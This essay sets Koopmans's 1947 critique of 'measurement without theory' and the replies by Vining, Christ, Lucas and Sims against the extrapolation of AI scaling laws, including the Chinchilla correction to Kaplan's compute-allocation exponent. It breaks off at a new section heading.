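# Koopmans's "Measurement Without Theory" and the extrapolation of AI trends

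## Koopmans's case against measurement without theory

*Measurement Without Theory* (1947) is Tjalling Koopmans's review of *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), a book by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell about the swings between boom and slump in an economy. Koopmans was an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago that built mathematical models of economies. Burns and Mitchell, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American institute, set out to describe business cycles in close detail before trying to explain them. Koopmans admired the description but thought it was a mistake to put off the explanation. Their disagreement bears on when a curve that fits past data can justifiably be extended into the future, a question that arises well beyond economics.

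AI forecasters routinely extend such curves. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), organisations such as Epoch AI and METR track and extrapolate trends in compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) and in scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing models). Many developers and investors also rely on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". An empirical regularity is a pattern that holds in past data, whether or not anyone knows why.

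### What Burns and Mitchell measured

In *Working Plans*, the opening chapter of their book, Burns and Mitchell (1946) defined a business cycle by features that an observer can check. Many economic activities expand at about the same time, then go through equally general recessions, contractions and revivals, and the revival leads into the next expansion. The sequence recurs, but not at fixed intervals. A cycle lasts from more than one year to ten or twelve, and it must not divide into shorter cycles of similar character and nearly the same amplitude. Burns and Mitchell deliberately left causes out of the definition. Some theorists defined cycles as departures from economic equilibrium, but an observer cannot use that definition because an equilibrium cannot be observed.

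In *Preliminary Sketch of the Statistical Analysis*, Burns and Mitchell (1946) applied their procedure to American coke production from 1914 to 1933. They removed the seasonal variation and marked the turning points, which were troughs (where output stopped falling and began to rise) and peaks (where it did the reverse). One cycle ran from a trough in November 1914 to a peak in July 1918 and down to another trough in May 1919. Output over that cycle averaged 4,246,000 short tons a month. They expressed each month's output as a percentage of this average, which made coke production comparable with share prices or interest rates.

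Next they divided the cycle into nine stages. The first, fifth and ninth each cover three months, centred on the opening trough, the peak and the closing trough. Stages two to four divide the expansion into thirds, and stages six to eight divide the contraction into thirds. Coke output was 55.5 per cent of its cycle average at the opening trough, 119.6 at the peak and 74.5 at the closing trough. The averages over the five cycles in the record were 72.7, 129.9 and 67.2.

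This method gave every series its own cycles, so Burns and Mitchell also needed a common calendar for each of the four countries they studied. For each country they listed "reference dates" for the troughs and peaks of business as a whole, starting from journalists' reports on the state of trade and amending the dates by trial and error as they analysed more statistics. A reference cycle runs from one reference trough to the next. They compared more than a thousand series with the calendars of their own countries to see which activities tended to turn early or late, and which moved in the opposite direction to business as a whole. Coke production, for example, peaked in July 1918, one month before the reference peak in August.

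Such averages are useful only if cycles stay roughly alike over the decades, and the later chapters test whether they did. The test used seven American series, which Burns and Mitchell (1946) described one by one in *Role of Averages in the Analysis*: pig iron production, orders for railroad freight cars, yields on railroad bonds, the interest rate on call money (loans repayable on demand), railroad stock prices, the number of shares traded, and bank clearings adjusted for price changes. The records covered fifty-odd to nearly eighty years. Individual cycles varied enormously. One expansion in stock prices lasted 84 months and another lasted 5.

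Burns and Mitchell (1946), in *Secular and Discontinuous Changes in Cyclical Behavior*, fitted straight lines to the lengths and sizes of successive cycles. In every series, the line accounted for at most 14 per cent of the variation in length and 16 per cent of the variation in size. They took this as evidence against any substantial long-run change. They wrote that large and significant changes in most of the measures would have forced them to give up the idea that long-run averages are a useful first approximation. They therefore recognized the danger in extending a pattern, and they checked for it by examining the pattern's own history.

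### Kepler and Newton

Koopmans began with a precedent that favours the empirical approach. Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets for years. Johannes Kepler found simple laws in such measurements that fitted past observations and predicted new ones, although he could not derive the laws from anything more fundamental. Isaac Newton later derived them from the law of gravitation. Koopmans called Newton's law "at once more elementary and more general" because it posits one simple property of matter and covers comets and falling stones as well as planets. He called *Measuring Business Cycles* an important contribution to the "Kepler stage" of economics. He granted that people can predict from a pattern they cannot explain, and that patient measurement can prepare the way for a theory.

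Newton could draw on Galileo's experiments as well as Kepler's laws, whereas economists cannot experiment on a whole economy by changing one cause at a time. But economists already know far more about what drives the economy than Kepler knew about why bodies move. They can ask consumers and firms about their motives, watch what they do, and consult their own experience as buyers. Koopmans concluded that economists should pursue the two stages together, and that this would be a shorter road to understanding business cycles, "perhaps even the only possible road".

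Planetary motion was also unusually easy to extrapolate. Koopmans cited the statistician Harold Hotelling's remark that celestial mechanics would have developed as a statistical science if the solar system had contained several bodies about as massive as the sun. Kepler's laws extrapolate well because the sun is far more massive than the planets, a fact about the underlying mechanism that Kepler had no way to establish.

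### Choosing what to record

The first of Koopmans's three arguments is that investigators cannot choose well what to measure without some idea of what produces it. Burns and Mitchell had briefly justified their seven series by saying that theoretical studies of business cycles stress the activities concerned and that the records are long. Koopmans allowed that these might be the best possible choices, but he wanted to know why. Large swings in call money rates may matter little if total employment holds steady. A slump in machinery output is less serious if the output of consumer goods rises to offset it. To know whether a series is relevant, an investigator needs a view of how fluctuations arise and whom they affect.

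Koopmans found the same gap in the measures, which Burns and Mitchell computed in much the same way whatever a series recorded. For example, they noticed that manufacturers' stocks of raw materials tend to rise and fall with business cycles, while stocks of finished goods tend to move the opposite way. Koopmans found this highly interesting and wanted to know what manufacturers were trying to do, but Burns and Mitchell went on to discuss formal rules for classing a series as "inverted".

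Even the reference cycle rests on a hypothesis. Giving an economy a single set of turning points assumes one underlying swing, to which each series responds in its own way. Koopmans compared this to the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that a single mental factor is common to all abilities. In both cases, investigators infer one underlying factor from many measures that move together. Koopmans thought the assumption might be a good first approximation, as circles are for the orbits of the planets. But he objected that it came from looking at many series, without reference to the behaviour of the people whose decisions produced them.

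If Koopmans meant that Burns and Mitchell used no theory at all, the charge is too strong. In *Working Plans*, they wrote that an investigator should use theories continuously, as hypotheses about which activities and relations deserve study. Theory guided their choice of what to study, but informally, so a reader could not tell which theory they had used or check whether it was right.

### Several causes behind one pattern

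Koopmans's second argument concerns prediction and policy, and it has remained influential much longer than the first. It depends on the idea of a structural equation, which describes one underlying mechanism, such as how buyers respond to price, how a tax rule works, or how much steel a furnace yields from given inputs. Several structural equations hold at once in any economy, and together they determine the prices and quantities that statisticians record. A pattern in the records may therefore reflect all of these equations jointly without resembling any one of them. The problem of identification is whether data can reveal a particular structural equation at all.

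A small invented market makes the difficulty concrete. Let p be the price and q the quantity sold, with

demand: q = 100 − p + u

supply: q = 20 + p + v

Here u and v are shocks, such as a change of taste or a good harvest. They average zero, have equal variance and are independent of each other. The market settles where the two equations agree:

p = 40 + (u − v)/2

q = 60 + (u + v)/2

Price averages 40 and quantity averages 60. A demand shock moves price and quantity in the same direction, while a supply shock moves them in opposite directions. The covariance of price and quantity is a quarter of the difference between the variances of the demand and supply shocks, which is zero because the shocks are equally variable. An analyst who sees only prices and quantities will therefore find no relation between them, and the best-fitting line will be flat at a quantity of 60. That line accurately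 summarizes the past, but it doesn't show that buyers take one unit less, and sellers offer one unit more, for every unit the price rises.

Now the government puts a tax of 10 on each unit sold. Sellers keep p − 10, so supply becomes q = 10 + p + v. The average price moves to 45 and the average quantity to 55. An analyst who extends the flat line still forecasts 60, since on that line quantity does not depend on price. No buyer or seller has changed the way they respond to the money they pay or keep. (Robert Lucas's critique of 1976 added that a policy may change those responses too.)

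More data of the same kind would not help the analyst. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, mixes them in fixed proportions and passes off the mixtures as demand and supply. In the invented market, his mixtures are a false demand equation, q = 73⅓ − p/3, and a false supply equation, q = 52 + p/5, each with its own shock. Both slopes have the expected signs, and every past observation fits the false pair exactly as well as the true pair. But with the tax, the false pair gives a quantity of 58.75, while the true answer is 55.

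Koopmans noted that the analyst could detect the deceit if there were grounds for assuming that the true shocks are independent, because the prankster's mixed shocks are not. That assumption is already theory. He also showed how other outside knowledge can help. Suppose the good is a crop, and rain raises supply but has no effect on demand. A wet season that adds 10 units to supply lowers the average price to 35 and raises the quantity to 65. The market has moved along the demand curve, so the analyst can infer that buyers take one more unit for each unit the price falls. Similarly, changes in buyers' incomes shift demand and reveal the slope of supply. With both slopes, the analyst could work out the effect of the tax before any government had tried one. The analyst can calculate the slopes from the data, but needs knowledge of farming and shopping to justify including rain in the supply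 equation and leaving it out of the demand equation.

### The objection that the pattern may simply last

Koopmans himself raised the natural objection that a forecaster need not care about the separate equations. If a regularity results from several kinds of behaviour, it will last as long as the behaviour does. The flat line in the invented market would forecast well for decades if tastes, costs and taxes followed the same patterns as before.

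Part of his reply was that scientists are curious, and that knowledge of behaviour carries over to other countries and periods in a way that a local pattern may not. The more important part was that habits and tastes drift, technology changes unevenly, and new policies or political events can alter conduct suddenly. Any one kind of behaviour may hold fairly steady for a time, but someone who relies on the overall pattern needs the whole system to hold steady, which Koopmans called "a much greater risk". He gave no figures, but if a pattern depends on ten structural equations, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next decade unchanged, the chance that all ten survive is about 60 per cent. A pattern can also break when nobody's response to price has changed. If demand shocks in the invented market became three times as variable as supply shocks, the slope of the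 fitted line would change from zero to one half.

Koopmans therefore called a regularity that nobody has traced to its causes "an instrument of unknown reliability". Unknown reliability can still be high, and such a regularity may go on yielding good forecasts for years. But its user has no way to tell beforehand when it will stop, or to correct the forecast on learning that technology or behaviour is about to change.

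Koopmans was harsher about policy, writing that an unexplained regularity is "of no help whatever" in judging what a proposed measure would do. The tax example supports this claim for an untried tax, but the claim is less convincing where the records include similar measures. If the government had taxed the same market on and off for fifty years, an analyst could have compared taxed years with untaxed ones and come close to the right answer without a theory of supply and demand, provided that the timing of the taxes was unrelated to the shocks. Koopmans partly conceded this when he remarked that deliberate changes in parts of an economy had incidentally added to economists' information. His argument is strongest against forecasts for conditions unlike any in the data.

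### How chance enters

His third argument is about statistical inference, and it concerns the finding that cycles had changed little over the decades. In the models Koopmans favoured, people respond to past prices and incomes, and every response includes a small random disturbance. These disturbances accumulate, so an economy whose structure never changes can produce a short, mild cycle followed by a long, violent one. Judging whether cycles have really changed therefore requires a stated assumption about where the disturbances enter and how large they are.

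Burns and Mitchell had used variance analysis to test whether business cycles changed over time, comparing the differences between early, middle and late groups of cycles with the differences within each group. They acknowledged that the test assumes independent observations, which successive cycles are not fully. Koopmans was more concerned that the test was weak. The record of bank clearings covers 660 months but only fifteen cycles, and reducing it to fifteen lengths and fifteen sizes discards most of the information. The test also ignored the known dates of wars and policy changes. Its failure to find change might therefore mean that there was little to find, or that the test could not detect it. Koopmans pointed out that the result had surprised Burns and Mitchell, since economic organisation had changed profoundly over the same period.

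Averaging could also create features that were not there. An analyst places a peak at the highest point in its neighbourhood, which is more likely than other points to contain a random upward error. Averaging many peaks does not cancel these errors, so the average profile is too sharp. This mattered because Burns and Mitchell believed that a triangular profile often describes cycles better than a smooth wave. A smooth wave suggests an economy that fluctuates around some natural level, while a triangle suggests one that moves steadily in one direction until it hits a limit. Koopmans ruled out the average profiles as evidence on this question, but he accepted other evidence in the book that at least a substantial share of cycles have sharp turns.

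Koopmans openly acknowledged that, to extract more from the data, his alternative required economists to add assumptions about behaviour and chance. These assumptions often cannot be tested with the same data, and the conclusions are only as sound as the assumptions. Koopmans thought the gain in precision and relevance justified this drawback, but the economist Rutledge Vining disagreed in a 1949 reply. Hongo's *T.C. Koopmans “Measurement without Theory” (1947)* traces the debate to Koopmans's review.

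## The case for measuring first, and what Lucas added

Rutledge Vining, a junior economist at the National Bureau, replied to Koopmans in May 1949. Koopmans answered in the same issue of the journal, and Vining added a rejoinder. Fucidji and Neris quote the exchange at length in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*. They side with Mitchell but point out where they think Vining went wrong.

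### Vining's reply

Vining's main complaint was that Koopmans had judged a work of discovery by the rules for testing. The economist Trygve Haavelmo, whose methods the Cowles Commission used, had divided empirical research into four problems: finding relationships that stay fixed while conditions around them change, testing theories about them, estimating their size, and using them to predict. Vining thought economics was still working on the first problem and that Koopmans had moved on too soon to estimation and prediction. A statistical test chooses between hypotheses already stated, so it is little use to an investigator who does not yet know which quantities the hypotheses should include. According to Fucidji and Neris, Vining took it for granted that a discerning observer starts with some framework in mind. He objected to demanding the full apparatus of estimation so early.

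Vining also questioned whether individual motives were the right place to start. He studied regions, and his examples were the growth and decline of cities and the flow of goods between them. He suggested that "the aggregate has an existence apart from its constituent particles", with behaviour that nobody could deduce from that of the particles. A traffic jam is a rough example, since it can drift backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. It supports less than Vining claimed, because a modeller can derive the jam from rules about how drivers brake. But observers could easily notice and measure such jams long before anyone worked out the rules.

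Koopmans wanted economists to build on the decisions of individuals with stable preferences, working under given laws and technology. Vining's most damaging point was that nobody had yet shown that this foundation accounted for business cycles. He allowed that it might turn out to be the right one, but argued that insisting on it without that evidence was "an unnecessary restriction upon economic research".

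Koopmans replied that economists have an advantage over physicists, who for a long time could doubt whether molecules were a useful idea. Economists are among the "molecules" of economic life, so they can study behaviour directly, even with small experiments. His argument required only that the link between people's information and their decisions persist on average across a group, not that every individual behave consistently. He also insisted that Burns and Mitchell state their hypotheses against clear alternatives, because otherwise no one could tell whether theirs were better. But he conceded that the search for hypotheses may not always mean choosing from a list drawn up beforehand.

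In his rejoinder, Vining accused Koopmans of a fallacy of composition, that is, of assuming that knowledge of the parts automatically gives knowledge of the whole. He asked again for evidence that structural equations were more stable than the patterns Burns and Mitchell had measured. Koopmans had explained how economists could learn about individuals, but he had not supplied that evidence. The econometrician Edmond Malinvaud, reviewing Koopmans's collected works in 1972, thought Vining's defence was well founded, because economists in the 1940s knew too little to stop looking for empirical regularities. But Fucidji and Neris think Vining misread Koopmans on policy. Vining objected to judging research by its usefulness to governments, while in their reading Koopmans was asking for theories that could predict.

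### One forecast for 1948

The Cowles Commission soon tested its own approach. Lawrence Klein had built a model of the American economy there from interwar data, with twelve estimated equations, for such things as consumption, investment and rents, and three accounting identities. Andrew Marshall checked it against 1946 and 1947 and found large errors. The consumption equation, for example, gave figures about 15 per cent too low. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, replaced or dropped the worst equations and estimated the model again. He used data for 1921 to 1941 and for 1946 and 1947, leaving out the war years because government controls had suspended ordinary economic behaviour. He then used the model to predict 1948, which he had not included in the estimates.

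Christ compared the results with two naive models, which are forecasts that use no theory. One assumes that next year will equal this year, and the other that the latest change will repeat. The figures for consumption and disposable income, in billions of dollars at 1934 prices, were:

| | Actual 1947 | Actual 1948 | Christ's model | No change | Repeat the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 81.7 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 |
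| Disposable income | 78.2 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.4 |

The model predicted a fall in both, and both rose. Each naive model had a smaller error than it did for seven of the thirteen variables. An alternative way of estimating the forecasting equations, which imposed more of the theory, did worse still. Yet nine of the model's ten estimated equations passed a separate test of whether their 1948 errors were unusually large compared with their past errors, so an equation can be as accurate as it was in the past and still forecast less accurately than an assumption of no change.

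Christ noticed that the no-change forecast was generally more accurate where a variable had moved less than usual, and the model was more accurate where it had moved more. This would strongly favour the model if a forecaster could tell in advance which variables were about to move, but Christ found no way to do so. He also gave the model an advantage by supplying the true 1948 values of government spending and other outside influences, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

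Milton Friedman, commenting on the paper, did not object to this help, since the model was meant only to predict what would happen given those influences. He regarded the naive models as the zero point on a scale, not as serious forecasting methods. In his view, a model that cannot beat "no change" has captured none of the forces that cause change. Christ had suggested that his model might still be preferable because it could predict the effects of a new policy. Friedman answered that a naive model can do that too, by predicting no effect. He called it "a pure act of faith" to trust a model about policy when it could not predict ordinary changes from year to year. He advised economists to study parts of the economy separately before trying to model the whole.

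Friedman was not a neutral judge. Dimand and Rivot (2020), in *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School*, note that Burns and Mitchell had been his teachers, and that in 1950 he published an elaborate defence of Mitchell as a theorist. In the late 1940s he also told the Rockefeller Foundation that he expected the Cowles experiment to fail. But his argument about policy does not depend on his loyalties, and Christ's figures gave it some support.

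Klein blamed Christ's data and methods. Christ's figures showed real output falling by more than 10 per cent between 1946 and 1947, although employment had risen by 2.5 million and the index of industrial production had risen from 170 to 187. Klein also thought Christ had discarded information by forecasting from simplified equations instead of solving the structural ones. He offered a smaller model that took the price level as an input, and it beat both naive models on four of six variables. However, its forecasts of 68 billion dollars for income and 73 billion for consumption were much less accurate than Christ's.

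Christ accepted most of the criticism of his data. When he made approximate corrections, the model's income forecast improved but its consumption forecast got worse, and a forecast of no change still beat the model on both. The model's score was also partly arbitrary. Klein pointed out that a model with ten estimated equations can make only ten independent predictions, so three of the thirteen variables should not count. Christ showed that the model could beat the no-change forecast on three to six of the remaining ten, depending on which three he left out.

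Klein and Friedman agreed that one year proves very little. If the model and a naive forecast were equally good and the thirteen variables were independent, the naive forecast would do better on at least seven of them half the time. In fact, income, consumption and employment tend to rise and fall together, which makes the evidence even weaker. Christ's test shows that Koopmans's confidence in theory was not yet justified, but not that Mitchell's method would have done better, since the test included no forecast based on it.

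Later comparisons, several of which Cooper (1972) reviewed in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, had mixed results. Christ tested two early versions of a successor to Klein's model, and again the naive models did better. Daniel Suits found that a later version beat those same naive models, but Jon Cunnyngham found that forecasts computed from each variable's own past beat the successor model. A model built at the Wharton School did better over five years than several leading business forecasters, but its operators had used their own judgement to adjust its forecasts. Cooper also warned that such comparisons are often unequal. For example, it is easier to predict national output with a model that takes exports as given than with one that must predict exports too.

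### Why a new policy can break a good equation

Christ had hoped that his model would be useful for policy even if it forecast no better than a naive one. Lucas argued almost the reverse in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), that the large models of his day forecast well over short periods but could give no useful information about the effects of alternative policies. The Lucas critique is that relationships estimated under one policy will shift under another, because people change their behaviour in response.

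Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. The models of the time implied that a government could raise output permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas instead supposed that a seller who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell at once whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. She has reason to produce more only in the first case, so she compares the price with the general rise she had expected. Across the economy, output goes above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected.

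Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain in output as a percentage of its normal level is

gain = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years inflation varies at random around 2 per cent, and people sensibly expect 2 per cent. A year of 3 per cent inflation brings a gain of 2, and a year of 1 per cent brings a loss of 2. An economist who plots these years finds that the line gain = 2 × inflation − 4 fits them perfectly. If the government asks what 5 per cent inflation would achieve, an economist using the line would predict a gain of 6.

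In the first year of the new policy, the promised gain occurs because people still expect 2 per cent inflation. If they expect 3.5 per cent the next year, the gain falls to 3, and once they expect 5 per cent it is zero. The government then has permanently higher inflation and no gain in output. If it goes back to 2 per cent, output drops 6 per cent below normal until expectations come down again. Sellers still respond to surprises exactly as they did before, but the 4 in the fitted line was twice the expected rate of inflation, so it becomes 10 once people expect 5 per cent. More years of data from the old policy would not have revealed this, because expectations never changed under it.

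The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, sellers respond less to a price rise when general inflation is erratic, because the rise is more likely to reflect general inflation. Suppose the slope of 2 comes from a period when general inflation and the prices of particular goods were equally unpredictable. If the variance of general inflation then triples, the slope falls to 1. A government that tries to exploit the relationship with frequent inflation surprises will therefore weaken it.

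A second example, about taxes, shows that the error can also go in the other direction. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit affects firms' spending on equipment, using a method that treated every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms will buy equipment sooner. Lucas calculated that if a credit lasted one year on average and was absent for five, switching it on could raise investment about four and a half times as much as their method implied. He conceded that the true ratio was probably smaller, because he had assumed that firms could adjust fully within a year.

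Koopmans had warned before Lucas that new policies can alter conduct suddenly and so break a regularity. In a passage of his review that the economist Glasner quotes, he complained that Burns and Mitchell had not discussed prediction "with or without structural change". Christ also wrote that a new policy can often amount to a change of structure, but he expected economists to know what the change would be. Lucas himself said that Jacob Marschak, a former director of the Cowles Commission, and other founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms.

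Lucas added an explanation of how a change of policy can break an economic pattern. People act on forecasts, and sensible forecasts depend on what the government usually does, so the equations that describe people's behaviour implicitly depend on the old policy. Koopmans had recommended relying on structural equations when a surface pattern fails. Lucas applied his argument to models built from such equations. He argued that their equations for consumption, investment and prices were also patterns that a change of policy could break.

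### Forecasting and policy evaluation

Lucas thought the problem was "fundamental" for judging policies but "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and he did not conclude that the models were useless. He even took the increasing sophistication of naive models as a compliment to the forecasters, whose work had made those improvements necessary.

Lucas explained the difference by looking at what forecasters did. If their equations were stable, old data would be as useful as new. But forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947, regularly re-estimated their equations, and adjusted their forecasts when recent errors had all gone in the same direction. In the inflation example, a forecaster who did this would notice the gains shrinking and lower the line each year. Her next forecast would be roughly right, even if she knew nothing about expectations, but she would still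 be badly wrong about the eventual result of a permanent move to 5 per cent. A good record of such forecasts is therefore no evidence that a model can be used to compare policies.

Lucas rejected as "both false and misleading" the hope that advice about the next few months is safe because expectations change slowly. If the government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, households know that their after-tax income will soon recover. They keep spending much as before, so the share of that income they spend jumps immediately. Slow changes matter too, because a policy that looks good for a year may have harmful effects later.

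Lucas's critique shows that behaviour can shift with policy, but the size and speed of the shift have to be measured. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the rule a government follows. This requires more theory than Koopmans asked for, because the forecaster must work out what people will expect from the rule. It also requires a rule that people understand, so it works for fewer policies than governments would like. Lucas saw little hope of predicting the effects of improvised measures by this or any other method.

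### Sims and the return to little theory

Christopher Sims responded to the same difficulties by using less theory. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), he argued that the restrictions behind the large models were "incredible". Economists had to leave some variables out of an equation to identify it, and Sims thought they often did so without good grounds for believing that those variables had no effect. Expectations made these omissions harder to justify. For example, if buyers who see a wet season expect lower prices and postpone their purchases, rain affects demand as well as supply, and economists can no longer use it to identify the demand for a crop.

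Sims proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable in a model from the recent values of all of them. With six variables and four quarters of history, each equation has 24 coefficients on past values, all estimated from the data. The economist still needs some theory to choose the variables, as Koopmans would have pointed out. To trace the effect of an unexpected change in, say, the money supply, she also has to assume which variables can respond to which others within the same quarter.

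Sims's approach was closer to Vining's than to Koopmans's in how little it assumed about behaviour, but it kept the explicit treatment of chance that Koopmans had demanded. Sims also argued, most fully in later work, that governments seldom adopt an entirely new rule, and that past data can be a reasonable guide to the effects of the more familiar decisions they mostly make. In the inflation example, such a model could predict the effects of a year of 3 per cent inflation under the old policy, but it would still overestimate the benefits of a permanent move to 5 per cent.

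## Scaling laws: can a fitted curve be trusted without an explanation?

Sims, like the economists before him, had to work with whatever data history supplied. AI researchers can produce their own, by training models of many sizes and recording how each turns out. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss with a formula that has since become standard:

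loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Statistical theory suggests this division into three parts, but researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b purely from finished training runs. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text.

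*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) quotes constants that Epoch AI re-estimated from Hoffmann's results: E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The predicted loss is E plus a size term, A/N^a, and a data term, B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its size term is 0.050 and its data term 0.132, for a loss of 2.00. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its terms are 0.082 and 0.075, for a loss of 1.97. The fit implies that Gopher is too large for the amount of text in its training data.

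The formula has no term for the network's design, the source of the text or the training procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues kept these nearly constant, using one family of networks and one large collection of text, and no run went through the whole collection. The fitted constants therefore describe networks of that family trained in that way on that text.

### What experiments add

Unlike the analyst in the invented supply-and-demand market, someone who trains models chooses N and D directly. If she doubles only N and the loss falls, the larger size caused the fall. The fitted curve therefore describes the effect of a deliberate change, which Koopmans thought an unexplained regularity could never do. She still does not know why the loss falls at that rate, or whether it will keep falling that way in models larger than any she has trained.

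The curves fit well over a very wide range. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers have also used such curves to forecast much larger runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after training began, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers are more likely to publish forecasts that succeed, so a forecast registered in advance is stronger evidence. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one model in the Delphi family, reports such a forecast for the family's largest member. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute and came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. The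 method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a curve fitted to small particle-physics models predicted the losses of five larger ones, which used up to 113 times the compute, to within 1 per cent.

These percentages make the forecasts look slightly better than they are, because most of the loss is E. E makes up 92 per cent of Chinchilla's loss, so an error of 0.2 per cent in the loss is about 2.5 per cent of the part that training can reduce. Even so, the forecasts easily pass the test that Christ's model of the American economy failed. The same formula gives a loss of 2.25 for a model with Chinchilla's proportions and 1/300 of its compute, so a naive forecast of no change from that model would miss Chinchilla's loss by 14 per cent.

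A good fit does not guarantee a good forecast, however. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) left out E and fitted a pure power law to five small models. At 12 billion parameters the forecast was too low by 0.50, and the average error on the three largest models was 22 per cent. Restoring E cut the average error to 5.9 per cent. But E is hard to estimate from small models, whose losses are still far above it. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of runs from the same small models. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because the estimates of E varied so much.

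The assumption about E can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs, one that rescales the signal before each processing block and one that rescales it after. If each design has its own E, the curves imply that rescaling afterwards eventually performs better, but only at sizes beyond those trained in the study. If both share one E, rescaling beforehand performs better at every size. The training runs were not enough to determine which assumption was right. Koopmans had accepted the same drawback in his own method.

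### The correction of 2022

The best-known failure of a scaling law concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute^0.73, which implies that a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. An exponent of 0.5 implies a model 10 times larger and 10 times more text for the same increase in compute.

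Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as the much larger Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. This is strong evidence against the old exponent, although it compares only two large models. They also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high budgets, so their own rule may still favour models that are too big. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other groups have also found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, but one found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

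The explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues offered for the discrepancy was largely wrong. They blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each adjustment to the parameters shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, which put short runs at a disadvantage. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the original procedure and then corrected it one step at a time, in a study of more than 900 runs. On one of their two collections of text, the exponent moved as follows:

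| Procedure | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Original procedure, repeated | 0.84 |
| Also count the work of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also tune other settings to each model size | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token. It accounts for most of the computation in the smallest models and little of it in large ones, so leaving it out made small models look smaller than they were and exaggerated how fast the best model size grew. The original warm-up, an opening period of gentle adjustments, was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. By contrast, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result of 0.50 could be reached without it.

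Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They generated artificial training curves from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using the earlier way of counting parameters and the earlier range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter, and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. They attribute much of the gap to whether embeddings are counted, whereas Porian and colleagues found that counting the output layer closed only about two-fifths of it. Both studies found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little.

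Better experiments exposed the error without anyone needing to know why loss follows a power law. This favours Vining's view that further measurement can correct earlier errors. But Koopmans's first argument, about choosing what to record, also applies. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because this gave cleaner curves, much as Burns and Mitchell chose measures that made their series comparable. Someone who had asked how a small model's compute is divided among its parts would have had a reason to distrust the cleaner curve. That takes only modest knowledge, closer to bookkeeping than to a theory of learning. The mistake still mattered, because developers used the rule to choose the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models. By the 2022 estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on over 4 trillion tokens, but GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

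Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends could not all continue. Under their rule for dividing the compute budget, the supply of training text grew so slowly that their data trend allowed loss to fall only as compute^−0.03, but their compute trend predicted a fall of compute^−0.05. The two lines crossed at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and they expected their laws to fail by then. But if text grows as compute^0.5, their data trend allows a fall of about compute^−0.048, and the conflict almost vanishes. Comparing the curves had correctly shown that something was wrong, but had not identified the budget rule as the likely cause.

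### From loss to task scores

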